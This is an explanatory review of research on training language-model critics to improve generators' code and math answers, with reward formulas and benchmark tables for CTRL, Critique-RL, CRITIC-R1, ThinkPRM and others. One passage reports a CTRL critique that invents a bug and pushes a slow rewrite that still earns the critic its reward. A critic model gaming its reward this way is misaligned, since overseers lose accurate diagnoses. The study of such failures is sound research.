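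Xie and colleagues stop revising once the critic approves a program, so revision can break a correct program only when the critic raises a false alarm. The supervised critic raised more false alarms, which largely explains the 25 broken programs.

The reinforced critic rejected 37% of the correct programs, slightly more than the untrained critic's 34%, yet the generator broke far fewer of them. On these figures, about two thirds of the untrained critic's false alarms led to a broken program, compared with less than a third of the reinforced critic's. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the critic to give advice that does little harm when the program is already correct. A critic could do this by describing a sound way to solve the problem, which would help the generator whether or not the first program had a bug.

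### More rounds and stronger generators

The team trained the critic on single revisions, but it kept raising the score over several rounds. On CodeContests, the score rose to 14.18% after two rounds, 15.15% after three and 16.24% after five, more than double the starting score. Five rounds with the untrained critic gave 9.21%, which suggests that extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. The improvement slowed quickly, presumably because the problems left after the first repairs were harder. If the generator had kept fixing and breaking programs at its first-round rates, the score would have reached about 22% after five rounds.

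Xie and colleagues also paired the critic with GPT-4o as the generator and tried two other tests: recent LiveCodeBench problems and MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks.

| Generator and test | First attempt | Untrained critic, 1 round | Reinforced critic, 1 round | Untrained critic, 5 rounds | Reinforced critic, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, CodeContests | 7.9% | 8.4% | 11.8% | 9.2% | 16.2% |
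| Qwen, LiveCodeBench | 30.5% | 32.1% | 33.2% | 29.6% | 33.4% |
| Qwen, MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 76.0% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o, CodeContests | 20.6% | 20.2% | 23.0% | 19.5% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o, LiveCodeBench | 32.3% | 35.4% | 33.4% | 35.5% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP+ | 77.7% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 76.1% | 77.9% |

The GPT-4o result on CodeContests is the most relevant to whether a weak critic can supervise a strong model. GPT-4o solved 20.61% of the problems alone and 25.45% after five rounds with a critic whose base model solves 7.88%. When GPT-4o critiqued its own solutions for five rounds, it stayed at 20.61%. The critic had been trained with a different generator, so what it learned was useful beyond the model it trained with.

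It doesn't carry over to the other tests. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic than with the reinforced one. On MBPP+, Qwen fixed fewer programs with the reinforced critic than with the untrained one (2.43 points against 3.49), and came out ahead only because it broke fewer (1.43 against 3.49). Breaking fewer programs matters a great deal when 78% of them are right to begin with, but it is better evidence that the critic avoids prompting harmful changes than that it can find bugs.

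The critic's verdicts transferred moderately well to JudgeBench, where a judge chooses between two GPT-4o answers to questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The critic wrote several critiques of each answer and chose the answer it called correct more often. It was right 64.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and was comparable overall to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of the time.

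### New programs instead of repaired ones

CTRL's critic led to large changes in the code, though a critic that finds a bug should often lead to a small one. Xie and colleagues compared CodeContests programs before and after revision, first renaming the variables so that name changes wouldn't count. The average similarity, where 1 means identical, was 0.482 with the untrained model as critic and 0.313 with the trained critic.

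The revised programs also tended to be slow. On LiveCodeBench, 10.54% of first attempts timed out, compared with 8.93% of revisions after a critique by GPT-4o and 16.61% after one by CTRL's critic. The team attributes this to the critic leading to more comprehensive solutions, which take longer to run. Alternatively, the critic may steer the generator towards simple methods that are easy to get right but slow to run.

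One of the critiques that Xie and colleagues print fits the second explanation. The task is to count the substrings of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program adds the number of substrings with at most k zeros to the number with at most k ones, so it counts a substring twice when both conditions hold. For the string "1" with k = 1, it returns 2 instead of 1. Subtracting the number of substrings that meet both conditions would fix the error.

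The critique does mention the overlap, but in a muddled sentence about the program miscalculating an intersection, which the program never calculates. It then claims that the program misses some substrings. This error is invented, because the program's counting method covers them all. The critique advises replacing that method with nested loops that check every substring. A generator that follows this advice will get the right answer and the critic will get its reward, but the new program will be slower and keep little of the old one.

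Rewriting can be the right advice, though. In another printed example, the program has to decide whether numbers around a circle can satisfy a list of "equal" and "not equal" signs between neighbours. Its loop overwrites the first number at the end, so the final check never finds a conflict and the program always answers yes. The critique points to roughly the right place, where the circle closes, but doesn't say what goes wrong there. It recommends grouping the positions that must be equal and then looking for contradictions, which works. Correcting the overwritten number would not have been enough, because the program picks a new, larger number at every "not equal" sign and would still reject "not equal, not equal, equal", which 1, 2, 1 satisfies.

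The third example is unusable because its critique discusses a different program from the one printed beside it, probably through a pasting error. Nobody has counted how often CTRL's critic names the real bug, and two readable examples are too few to estimate it. Still, the drop in similarity, the timeouts and the harmless false alarms all suggest that the critic became good at proposing approaches its generator can carry out, and finding the bug is only one way to do that. This tendency may have begun in the supervised stage, where the hint for a program that failed every test was to ask for a fresh start.

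### The same reward before and after CTRL

The idea of rewarding a critic for improving another model's answers goes back at least to *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023). *RL4F* trained T5-large, with 770 million parameters, to critique the answers of a fixed GPT-3 more than 200 times its size. The tasks were summarising stories, planning everyday actions and sorting words alphabetically. The critic's reward was the similarity between GPT-3's revised answer and a reference answer. *RL4F* used PPO because it worked best in early experiments, so PPO's failure in CTRL doesn't show that it fails for critics in general.

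The sorting task gives the clearest evidence because each answer is either right or wrong. GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly at first. After critiques from a supervised critic, the score fell to 38.9%. That critic had learned from artificial mistakes, such as a missing or repeated word, which didn't match the mistakes GPT-3 made. With a critic trained by reinforcement learning, the score rose to 66.1%.

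That is a recovery of 27 points, but Akyürek and colleagues also ran a control that is missing from RefCritic and CTRL. They gave GPT-3 the fixed instruction "Improve the answer" in place of a critique, and it scored 65.9%. On a test of about 1,000 lists, the trained critic therefore led to only about two more correct lists than an instruction with no information about the errors. Accurate critiques raised the score to 75.9%, so a better critic could have helped much more. The trained critic did better on planning, where one measure of overlap with the reference plan was 22.1 with its critiques, 15.8 with the fixed instruction and 40.7 with critiques by people.

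Many tasks have no unit tests or reference answers. For these, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, used a judge model's preferences instead. In RCO (Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization), the critic writes four critiques of an answer and the generator writes five revisions from each. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compares each revision with the original answer twice, with the order swapped the second time. A revision scores 1 if the judge prefers it, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge prefers the original. The average of a critique's ten scores is its critique utility (CU).

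Training then moves the critic towards a target that favours useful critiques:

target probability of a critique ∝ original probability × exp(CU / β)

The constant β sets how strongly utility counts. With β = 0.5, a critique with a utility of 0.9 gains a factor of e (about 2.7) over one with a utility of 0.4. Like SFT, this method uses a fixed set of critiques collected before training, but it keeps the bad ones and trains the critic to make them less likely.

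Yu and colleagues tested critics on answers by five Llama models. They compared RCO with training on direct preferences, in which the judge picked the better of two critiques. The table's first column of figures gives the average preference score of the revised answers, as judged by GPT-4. The other columns give accuracy after revision on mathematics (MATH and GSM8K) and code (MBPP+).

| Feedback to the generator | Preference score | MATH | GSM8K | MBPP+ |
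|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, first answer | – | 17.1% | 42.1% | 32.9% |
| Revision without a critique | 72.6 | 22.9% | 54.4% | 36.5% |
| Llama-3-8B critic, untrained | 75.8 | 25.4% | 58.1% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3-8B critic, direct preferences | 72.9 | 21.9% | 60.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3-8B critic, RCO | 84.3 | 32.3% | 71.0% | 40.3% |
| Llama-3-70B critic, untrained | 82.2 | 36.9% | 76.1% | 39.3% |

A second attempt without any critique accounts for about two fifths of RCO's gain on the two mathematics tests and half of its gain on code. The rest is still large, at 16.6 points on GSM8K, and is stronger evidence that the critiques help than RL4F's two lists, but it doesn't show that the critic found the errors. The untrained 70B critic did even better on mathematics, perhaps because a model that can solve the problem can pass on the method or the answer to the five generators, three of which were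 older and weaker Llama-2 models.

People also rated the critiques and revisions for 200 answers. They preferred RCO's critiques 38.0% of the time and those of the critic trained on direct preferences 29.5% of the time, with ties in the rest. The gap was wider for the revised answers, at 47.5% to 27.0%. On dialogue tasks, however, they preferred the critiques from the critic trained on direct preferences, by 42.5% to 25.0%. Yu and colleagues found that those critiques were often richer and more thorough in their analysis but vaguer about what to change, and were sometimes wrong about what was at fault.

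## Critique-RL: what rewarding only the revised answer leaves out

CTRL rewarded its critic only for the revised program, not for a correct verdict. *Critique-RL*, which Zhiheng Xi and colleagues published in October 2025, compares three rewards that depend on the revised answer and finds that none of them trains a critic to judge well. It then adds a separate reward for the verdict.

### Three rewards for a revision

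The first experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. Xi's team trained one copy as the generator, teaching it to solve problems and to revise its solutions after a critique, and then kept it fixed. A second copy became the critic. The team first gave it supervised training on critiques written by the instruction-tuned version of the same model, using only those that had led to a correct revision. They then trained the critic with reinforcement learning, using a different reward in each run.

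Let s be 1 if the first solution is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let s′ be the same for the revised solution. The rewards were:

- the refinement reward: s′
- a change reward: s′ − s
- a fix-weighted reward: s′ if the first solution was wrong, and 0.2 × s′ if it was right

| Solution before and after revision | Refinement reward | Change reward | Fix-weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
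| Right, then right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With the refinement reward or the change reward, the generator turned fewer correct solutions into wrong ones but fixed hardly any more of the wrong ones. Xi's team call these critics conservative because the critics encouraged the generator to leave its answer alone. With the fix-weighted reward, the generator fixed more wrong solutions but kept turning correct ones into wrong ones, and the team call this critic aggressive. Under every reward, the critic got better at judging either correct or wrong solutions and worse at judging the other kind.

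### What the formulas imply

Xi's team suggest that all these rewards leave out judgement because they depend on the generator's answers. The formulas allow a more specific explanation, though the paper does not make this inference.

The change reward subtracts s from the refinement reward. Because s is fixed before the critic writes its critique, the subtraction is the same for every critique of a given solution and doesn't affect which critique scores higher. On average, the two rewards push training in the same direction, so it isn't surprising that both produced conservative critics.

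The fix-weighted reward is the refinement reward with correct solutions counted at a fifth of their value. The lower weight matters when the critic is unsure. Suppose that flagging a wrong solution leads to a repair 20% of the time, that flagging a correct one spoils it 40% of the time, and that the generator changes nothing when the critic approves. These numbers are invented, but CTRL's untrained critic did even more harm with its false alarms. If p is the chance that the solution is wrong, flagging it adds 0.2p to the expected refinement reward and subtracts 0.4(1 − p), so flagging raises the expected reward only when p is above 67%. Under the fix-weighted reward, the loss shrinks to 0.08(1 − p), and flagging raises the expected reward when p is above about 29%.

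Changing this threshold makes a critic better at judging correct solutions and worse at judging incorrect ones, or the reverse, which is the pattern Xi's team observed. It does not make the critic better at telling them apart.

In principle, the refinement reward should also teach the critic to judge solutions correctly, since better verdicts lead to more correct answers. But the signal is weak. In the example, a critic that correctly flags a wrong solution gets no reward four times out of five because the repair fails, whereas a judgement reward would credit it every time.

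The effect of the fix weighting also depends on the training algorithm. Suppose a critic writes four critiques of a correct solution, and the generator makes the solution wrong after one of them. The refinement rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the fix-weighted rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the weighting cancels out, and in both cases the advantages are +0.58 for each harmless critique and −1.73 for the harmful one. Xi's team used RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) for their final method. RLOO compares each reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the weighting still has an effect.

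The cancellation happens only if all the critiques in a group are about the same solution. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared attempts that began with different first answers to the same science question. They trained the answering model, not a critic, to respond well when a user challenges, questions or supports its answer. Their reward is +1.0 for correcting a wrong answer, +0.6 for keeping a right one, −1.0 for abandoning a right one and −0.1 for staying wrong.

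In an experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model, rewarding only the final answer raised the gain from the second turn from 0.11 points before training to just 0.17. Scoring the four outcomes separately raised it to 4.21 points, and adjusting the weights raised it to 5.10. The adjusted weights favor keeping correct answers over fixing wrong ones, because abandoning a correct answer lowers the reward by 1.6 compared with keeping it, while correcting a wrong answer raises the reward by only 1.1 compared with leaving it wrong.

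### Verdict first, then advice

*Critique-RL* deals with judgement before it deals with advice. Training has three parts:

1. Supervised training gives the critic the format. The team used 6,000 critiques, 2,000 for each of three sets of problems.
2. In stage one, the critic gets only the judgement reward. It also has to judge each step of the solution, but the reward ignores those judgements.
3. In stage two, the reward is s′ + 0.2v, where v is 1 for a correct verdict. A penalty discourages the critic from drifting away from its stage-one version.

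Each of the two reinforcement stages lasts 500 steps. In the invented example, the extra 0.2v lowers the threshold for flagging from 67% to 60%. The paper's main text gives the weight as 0.2, but an appendix gives 0.9, which would lower the threshold to 54%. RefCritic trains in the same order, but rewards refinement only for wrong solutions that the critic has flagged.

For the main experiments, the team trained generators on about 22,000 worked solutions and 12,000 examples of revision, and re-ran CTRL in the same set-up. The table gives judgement accuracy on MATH, and accuracy after revision on MATH, GSM8K and AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

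| Model size and critic | MATH | Judgement on MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, no critic | 36.9% | – | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| 3B, supervised | 44.2% | 66.5% | 69.1% | 46.5% |
| 3B, CTRL re-run | 46.1% | 69.3% | 70.6% | 53.5% |
| 3B, Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% | 75.9% | 56.7% |
| 7B, no critic | 45.7% | – | 75.7% | 63.4% |
| 7B, supervised | 51.8% | 67.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| 7B, CTRL re-run | 53.9% | 71.4% | 81.4% | 65.0% |
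| 7B, Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% | 87.7% | 65.8% |

With the 3B generator, a critic that always answered "wrong" would score 63.1% for judgement on MATH. The supervised critic scores 66.5% and the re-run CTRL 69.3%, neither much better. Critique-RL scores 82.8%, so it must really be able to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

Critique-RL's lead in final accuracy is less certain in places. On AQuA, the 7B critic's lead over CTRL is only two of 254 questions. Xi's team also report the best results from training, which tends to overstate a method's performance. When they changed one setting at a time by a small amount on GSM8K, the 3B critic scored between 74.2% and 74.7% rather than 75.9%. Even the lowest of those scores is more than three points above CTRL's.

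### A supervised critic that helped

In Critique-RL, supervised training alone raised the 3B generator's accuracy on MATH by 7.3 points, whereas it barely helped in RefCritic and CTRL. So supervised critics do not always fail, and one difference between the experiments is how the generator was trained. Critique-RL's generator had been trained on 12,000 examples of revising a solution after a critique. The generators in the other two experiments had no such training, and may have failed to use critiques that Critique-RL's generator could have used.

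The choice of examples may have helped too. Tang and colleagues kept critiques with a correct verdict, while Xi's team kept critiques that had led to a correct revision, which selects for advice the generator can act on.

Some of the 7.3 points may not come from the critique. A generator trained on successful revisions may have learned to improve its solutions whatever the critic writes, and *Critique-RL* has no control in which the generator revises without a critique. The same supervised recipe also failed on AQuA, where the 3B generator lost nine correct answers and the 7B generator lost ten.

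Repeating the supervised step can close part of the gap to reinforcement learning. In STaR, the critic writes new critiques and trains again on those that lead to correct revisions. This brought the 7B generator to 54.1% on MATH, about level with CTRL's 53.9%, but on AQuA it did worse than using no critic. At least on MATH with the larger model, using the refinement reward in reinforcement learning was no clear improvement over using it to filter critiques.

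### Better verdicts without better revisions

To see what each part of the training contributes, Xi's team removed or replaced them in turn, using the 3B model.

| Training after the supervised start | MATH | Judgement on MATH | AQuA | Judgement on AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |
| Stage one only | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 68.2% |
| Stage two only | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
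| Both, no verdict term or drift penalty in stage two | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |
| Both, change reward in stage two | 48.2% | 82.6% | 53.9% | 68.4% |
| Both, fix-weighted reward in stage two | 47.7% | 82.0% | 54.7% | 68.4% |

After stage one, Critique-RL's critic judged MATH solutions correctly 78.7% of the time, against 69.3% for the re-run CTRL. Yet the generator's revised answers were right 45.9% of the time with Critique-RL's critiques and 46.1% with CTRL's. CTRL's critic presumably made up for its less accurate verdicts with better advice, which its refinement reward had trained it to give.

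Judgement accuracy also improved more than the accuracy of the revised answers during training. Over the first 300 steps of stage one, judgement accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.7%, while accuracy after revision rose by only 0.7 points. In stage two, judgement accuracy rose by about four more points and accuracy after revision by 2.7 points. Similarly, with another model, Llama3.2-3B, the Critique-RL critic's judgement accuracy on GSM8K was nine points higher than the CTRL critic's, but accuracy after revision was only 0.75 points higher.

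This is hard to reconcile with RefCritic, where the judgement reward accounted for most of the gain. One possible reason for the difference is that RefCritic's critics wrote thousands of tokens per critique, so the checking they did to reach a verdict also produced material for repairing the solution. Another is that RefCritic's generator revised only flagged solutions, which gave a correct verdict more influence over the final answer.

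Skipping stage one gave 47.6% on MATH, a point below the full method, with half as many training steps. So the order of the rewards matters less than having both. Without the verdict term and the drift penalty, the critic's accuracy at judging answers on AQuA fell from 68.2% after stage one to 61.6%, about the same as the supervised critic's. A critic can evidently get worse at judging answers when only the revised answer is rewarded.

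Comparing the change reward with the refinement reward gives a rough idea of how much chance can affect these scores. If both rewards push training in the same direction, they should produce equally good critics. The two critics' scores differ by 0.4 points on MATH but by 2.8 points, or seven questions, on AQuA, so most of the AQuA differences in the table are too small to interpret.

### Did the advice improve as well?

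Xi's team tried to isolate the effect of the critic's feedback by giving every method a perfect verifier, which reveals whether the first solution is right. With the verifier supplying the verdict, only the critic's feedback on wrong solutions can affect the result. All the methods improved, and Critique-RL still performed best. Its critic therefore gives more useful feedback as well as more accurate verdicts, although this doesn't necessarily mean that it diagnosed the errors.

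The Critique-RL team also assessed the critiques themselves, which neither RefCritic nor CTRL did systematically. They sampled 600 critiques after which the generator had corrected a wrong answer, and asked GPT-4o to evaluate them using the reference solutions. GPT-4o judged the verdict correct in 96.2% of these critiques and rated 93.3% high-quality.

These figures are encouraging, but all 600 critiques came from successful repairs, and the generator fails to repair most wrong solutions. The figures don't measure how often the critic misses the real error in those unrepaired solutions, or how often it invents errors in correct ones. There was also no comparison with successful critiques by the supervised critic, which might have scored just as well.

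One example in the paper shows that a critic can judge a solution correctly without giving useful advice. The critics from stage one and stage two both recognize that the solution is wrong, but the stage-one critic makes a poor suggestion and the revision fails. The stage-two critic makes a better suggestion, and the generator gets the right answer.

The critic compares well with majority voting as a use of computing time. When Xi's team trained the 7B generator itself by reinforcement learning, it scored 49.8% on MATH with one solution and 56.8% with a majority vote over twelve. Without that training, the generator scored 58.4% with one solution, one critique from the critic and one revision.

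### Unseen tasks

The team trained the critics on problems from MATH, GSM8K and AQuA, then tested them on two other datasets without further training. On SVAMP, which contains simple word problems, the 7B generator's accuracy rose from 80.3% to 89.7%, compared with 85.1% with CTRL. On TheoremQA, whose questions apply theorems from mathematics, physics, engineering and finance, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 21.4%, only 0.3 points higher than with CTRL.

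The same 7B critic also helped stronger generators. On MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, it raised Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's accuracy from 79.1% to 80.3%, and it judged solutions correctly 89.2% of the time. CTRL's critic judged them correctly 79.4% of the time, about what it would have scored by calling every solution right.

The TheoremQA results are weak evidence that the critic finds errors, although the gains look more impressive. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, rose from 21.6% to 30.4% with Critique-RL's critic, but it also reached 29.0% with CTRL's critic, whose judgement accuracy was 21.3%. Since the model was right 21.6% of the time, CTRL's critic must have approved nearly everything. The gain of more than seven points with that critic therefore came from the second attempt, not from any error that the critic found.

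Critique-RL's judgement accuracy there was 51.1%, more than double the other critics' scores, as Xi's team point out. Always answering "wrong" would have given 78.4%, so the critic still approved far too many wrong solutions on questions this far from its training.

### Tests by other teams

*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-stage idea to building interactive web pages. A browser tests each page against a list of requirements. The critic sees only the code and the requirements, and predicts which requirements the page fails. Its verdict score is its accuracy on failed requirements plus its accuracy on satisfied ones, minus 1, so a critic that always gives the same verdict scores zero. The other reward is the average improvement over three revisions. GRPO compares critiques within a group, and all the critiques in a group concern the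 same page, so subtracting the original page's score has no effect here either.

Unlike Xi's team, they trained one 9-billion-parameter model as generator, critic and reviser together. The scores below are for revised pages on two tests.

| Reward for the critic | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| Improvement only | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 39.5 | 33.2 |
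| Verdict first, then both | 41.5 | 38.9 |

Here the order does matter, especially on WebGen-Bench. The team also trained the model to revise its pages without any critique, a control that *Critique-RL* lacks. That model scored 40.0 on WebRise and 26.7 on WebGen-Bench, so the critic helped a great deal on one test but little on the other.

When Meng and colleagues re-ran Critique-RL, training only the critic and keeping the generator fixed, it scored 33.8 on WebRise and 28.5 on WebGen-Bench, compared with 32.8 and 31.1 for the same model without reinforcement learning. They describe no training of that generator to follow critiques, which may partly explain the poor results. If so, Critique-RL's results in mathematics depend on the generator as well as the critic.

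*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) instead starts with the judgement reward and adds a reward for successful revisions, to help distinguish sound critiques from those that reach the correct verdict through faulty reasoning. Adding this reward improved the model as both a critic and a generator.

### CRITIC-R1: training a critic to hold back

In *CRITIC-R1*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also aimed to make critics less aggressive, this time in question answering with retrieval. The generator, a 7B model, searches Wikipedia and answers from the passages it finds. The critic, a 3B model, gives a verdict, locates the error (in a retrieved passage, the reasoning or the final answer), explains it and proposes a fix.

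Critique-RL doesn't need a model stronger than the one it trains, whereas CRITIC-R1 relies on a strong teacher model, which the paper does not name. The teacher sees the correct answer and writes several critiques for each of 5,000 training examples. The majority verdict among those critiques becomes the reference, and a scoring rule picks the best critique that agrees with it.

Stage one mainly rewards the verdict and the required format. The verdict rewards are:

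| The answer is | Critic says "correct" | Critic says "incorrect" | Critic says "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.7 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Incorrect | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

If p is the chance that the answer is wrong, approving it has an expected reward of 0.7 − p and flagging it 1.5p − 1. Flagging is better than approving only when p is above 68%. The team included an "unsure" option so that the critic could abstain, but it is never the best choice, because even at 68% approving and flagging have a slightly positive expected reward. After training, the critic did use it less.

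GRPO probably undoes much of this design. A false alarm earns 1.7 less reward than the correct verdict, and a missed error earns only 0.8 less. But all the critiques in a group judge the same answer, so each group can contain only one of these two mistakes. When the critiques differ only in choosing "correct" or "incorrect", dividing by the spread of their rewards penalizes the two mistakes equally. The critic did become much more cautious, so other parts of the training must have contributed.

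Stage two keeps the verdict reward and adds rewards for the location, the reason and the fix, but only when the verdict is correct, so a plausible explanation of a wrong verdict gets no reward. CRITIC-R1 is the first of these methods to reward error localisation and the explanation directly. However, the program scores the reason by how many words it shares with the teacher's, and the fix by shared words and keywords. A sound explanation in different words therefore scores lower than it should, and a false one that mentions the right names can still get some reward.

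Across five sets of questions, accuracy averaged 3.0 points higher with the critic than without one. The share of correct answers that the critic flagged fell from 12.9% to 4.6%, but the share of wrong answers it flagged also fell, from 33.1% to 17.7%, so the trained critic misses more than four in five errors. Xiao and colleagues accept this because a missed error leaves the answer unchanged, while a false alarm can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

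As in Critique-RL, training the critic on verdicts produced only part of the improvement. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, accuracy was 48.6% without a critic and 46.8% with the untrained critic. It rose to 48.8% after stage one, which trained the critic on verdicts, and to 50.6% after stage two, which used diagnostic rewards. Stage one mostly undid the harm done by the untrained critic, and most of the gain over using no critic came in stage two. On Natural Questions, the corresponding figures were 51.6%, 48.4%, 53.3% and 57.5%.

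It is hard to establish how often the diagnoses lead to corrected answers. Xiao's team report correcting 38.9% of the wrong HotpotQA answers, but that would raise accuracy by 20 points rather than the actual 2, so the percentage must refer to a smaller group. They also tell the generator to solve the question afresh and treat the critique only as a hint, but they did not test a fresh attempt without the critique.

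## Supervised critics that worked, and why others fail

Supervised training did little to make the critics in RefCritic and CTRL more useful, but it helped Critique-RL's generator considerably on MATH. Other teams have built good critics with supervised training alone. Much seems to depend on which critiques the critic imitates.

### ThinkPRM: a thousand critiques with every step checked

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models on 1,000 critiques. The resulting critics, called ThinkPRM, outperformed classifiers trained on almost 100 times as many solutions.

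The solutions came from PRM800K, a collection of mathematical solutions in which people labelled each step as correct or incorrect. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the critiques, judging one step at a time. Khalifa's team kept a critique only if all its step judgements matched the human labels. They also discarded critiques that broke the format or exceeded 4,096 tokens, and kept roughly equal numbers of critiques for correct and incorrect solutions.

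This filter is much stricter than RefCritic's. A critique of the cosine solution that blames step 3 reaches the right verdict but fails because it approves step 2. A critique that flags step 2 for a false reason still passes, and the team acknowledges that some spurious critiques may remain.

The team tested the critics on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, and the table shows the results for one of them, OlympiadBench. An output is unusable if it has no readable verdict, often because the model repeated itself or reached the length limit.

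| Base model | F1 before | Unusable before | F1 after | Unusable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 51.4% | 76.3 | 1.4% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 18.2% | 73.4 | 1.1% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 13.3% | 87.3 | 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 7.9% | 73.1 | 15.1% |

The F1 here seems to score only the verdict on the whole solution, since random guessing gets 39.1, far more than it would if the critic had to identify the step with the error. So these scores don't show how often ThinkPRM finds the error, and they aren't comparable with ordinary ProcessBench scores.

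Some of the improvement comes from the model finishing more often. For R1-Qwen-14B, the share of unusable outputs fell by 11 points while F1 rose by 14.5. This can't explain QwQ's gain of 22.5 F1 points, because its unusable outputs became more common. But QwQ was very sensitive to the prompt. Before critic training, asking it to give the number of the first wrong step before its verdict raised its F1 from 50.6 to 65.4, about two thirds of the gain from training.

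### Fewer labels, more computation

The main baseline was a process reward model built on the same base model as ThinkPRM. This classifier was trained on all 712,000 step labels in PRM800K, which cover 98,000 solutions, while ThinkPRM was trained on 8,000 labels covering 1,000 solutions.

ThinkPRM scored up to 8 F1 points higher than the classifier on ProcessBench. The team also used both models to guide a search, in which a generator proposes several next steps and the verifier picks the most promising. On 100 problems from MATH-500, the 1.5B ThinkPRM led the classifier by about 5 points. When the verifiers helped choose among finished solutions in subjects outside their training, the 14B ThinkPRM led by 8 points on 86 physics questions and by 4.5 points on 200 programming problems. Each of these last three leads amounts to fewer than ten problems, but ThinkPRM was ahead in all three tests.

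The comparison is generous to ThinkPRM in one respect, because ThinkPRM needs much more computation for every solution it checks, even though it needs fewer labels. A classifier only has to read the solution, while ThinkPRM typically writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens about it. The extra computation does improve results, and when the team made ThinkPRM recheck its work on 200 olympiad-level problems, its lead over the 14B classifier reached 15 F1 points.

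*GenPRM* (2025) reports a similar success with 23,000 training examples, using critiques that also check steps by running code.

ThinkPRM is strong evidence that supervised training can produce a good judge. It is weaker evidence against Tang and colleagues' complaint in RefCritic, which was about the advice critics give rather than their verdicts, because ThinkPRM's experiments use the critic to choose among solutions and no generator revises its work after reading a critique.

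### Cheaper ways to choose critiques

Human labels for every step are expensive, so other teams have looked for checks that a model or a script can do.

*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCRIT, a method that filters critiques by checking their corrections. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is given a solution and a correct solution to the same problem, identifies the first wrong step and writes a corrected version. The same model then checks the correction, and SCRIT keeps the critique only if the correction passes. About half of the 665,000 critiques passed, ranging from 92% on grade-school problems to 27% on olympiad problems. The team trained the model on 170,000 of these, without showing it the correct solutions.

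The critic corrected 50.0% of the solutions that contained errors, up from 39.7%. Its F1 for identifying the first wrong step rose from 37.8 to 45.0. Unlike ThinkPRM's scores, this score measures error localisation. The increase in corrections is harder to interpret because the critic writes them itself and may have become better at solving problems instead.

*Critic-CoT* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2025) used a critique of a wrong solution for training only if it flagged a step and a revision starting from that step reached the right answer. Critiques of correct solutions had to approve every step. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the first batch of critiques. For the second, the model being trained, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, critiqued its own solutions, and a stronger model filled in where it kept failing.

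With repeated critique and revision, the trained model solved 57.8% of MATH-500, up from 50.4% for the original model. But 57.6% of its first answers were right, so revision added only 0.2 points, or one problem. Training on critiques had mainly made the model better at solving problems on the first try. On GSM8K, revision added 1.6 of the 3.7 points gained. The critic helped more as a filter. Discarding the solutions it rejected raised the accuracy of a majority vote over 512 solutions to each MATH-500 problem from 65.4% to 68.4%.

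Self-Critique Fine-Tuning uses the weakest filter of the three. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had reasoning models critique their own solutions and kept the critiques that correctly judged whether the solution was right. Training on these critiques raised R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 39.4% to 45.4%, while training on the same amount of the model's own correct solutions raised it only to 40.2%.

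This is a good result for problem solving, but it is weak evidence that the model can find errors. Wang's team do report an "effective reflection ratio", the share of all the model's reflections that occur in responses with a correct answer. If a model reflects equally often in right and wrong responses, this ratio equals its accuracy, so it can rise without any improvement in the reflections.

### Correct verdicts with bad reasons

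In RefCritic's case, the likely cause of failure is that the filter didn't test the critiques' reasoning. Of the proposed causes, this one has the best experimental support.

Khalifa's team trained R1-Qwen-1.5B separately on two sets of critiques. In the first set, of 65,000 critiques, every step judgement matched the human labels. In the second, of 128,000, only the final judgement had to be right. The second set produced a substantially worse verifier for guided search. The extra data should have helped, so the looser filter is the likely reason. The test does favour step-checked critiques somewhat, since guided search requires the verifier to judge unfinished solutions.

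SCRIT's team removed their filter in a smaller experiment with 10,000 training critiques.

| Training of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Correct answers after critique | F1 for first wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 37.8 |
| Critiques with checked corrections | 56.8% | 40.2 |
| Critiques with unchecked corrections | 56.0% | 37.2 |

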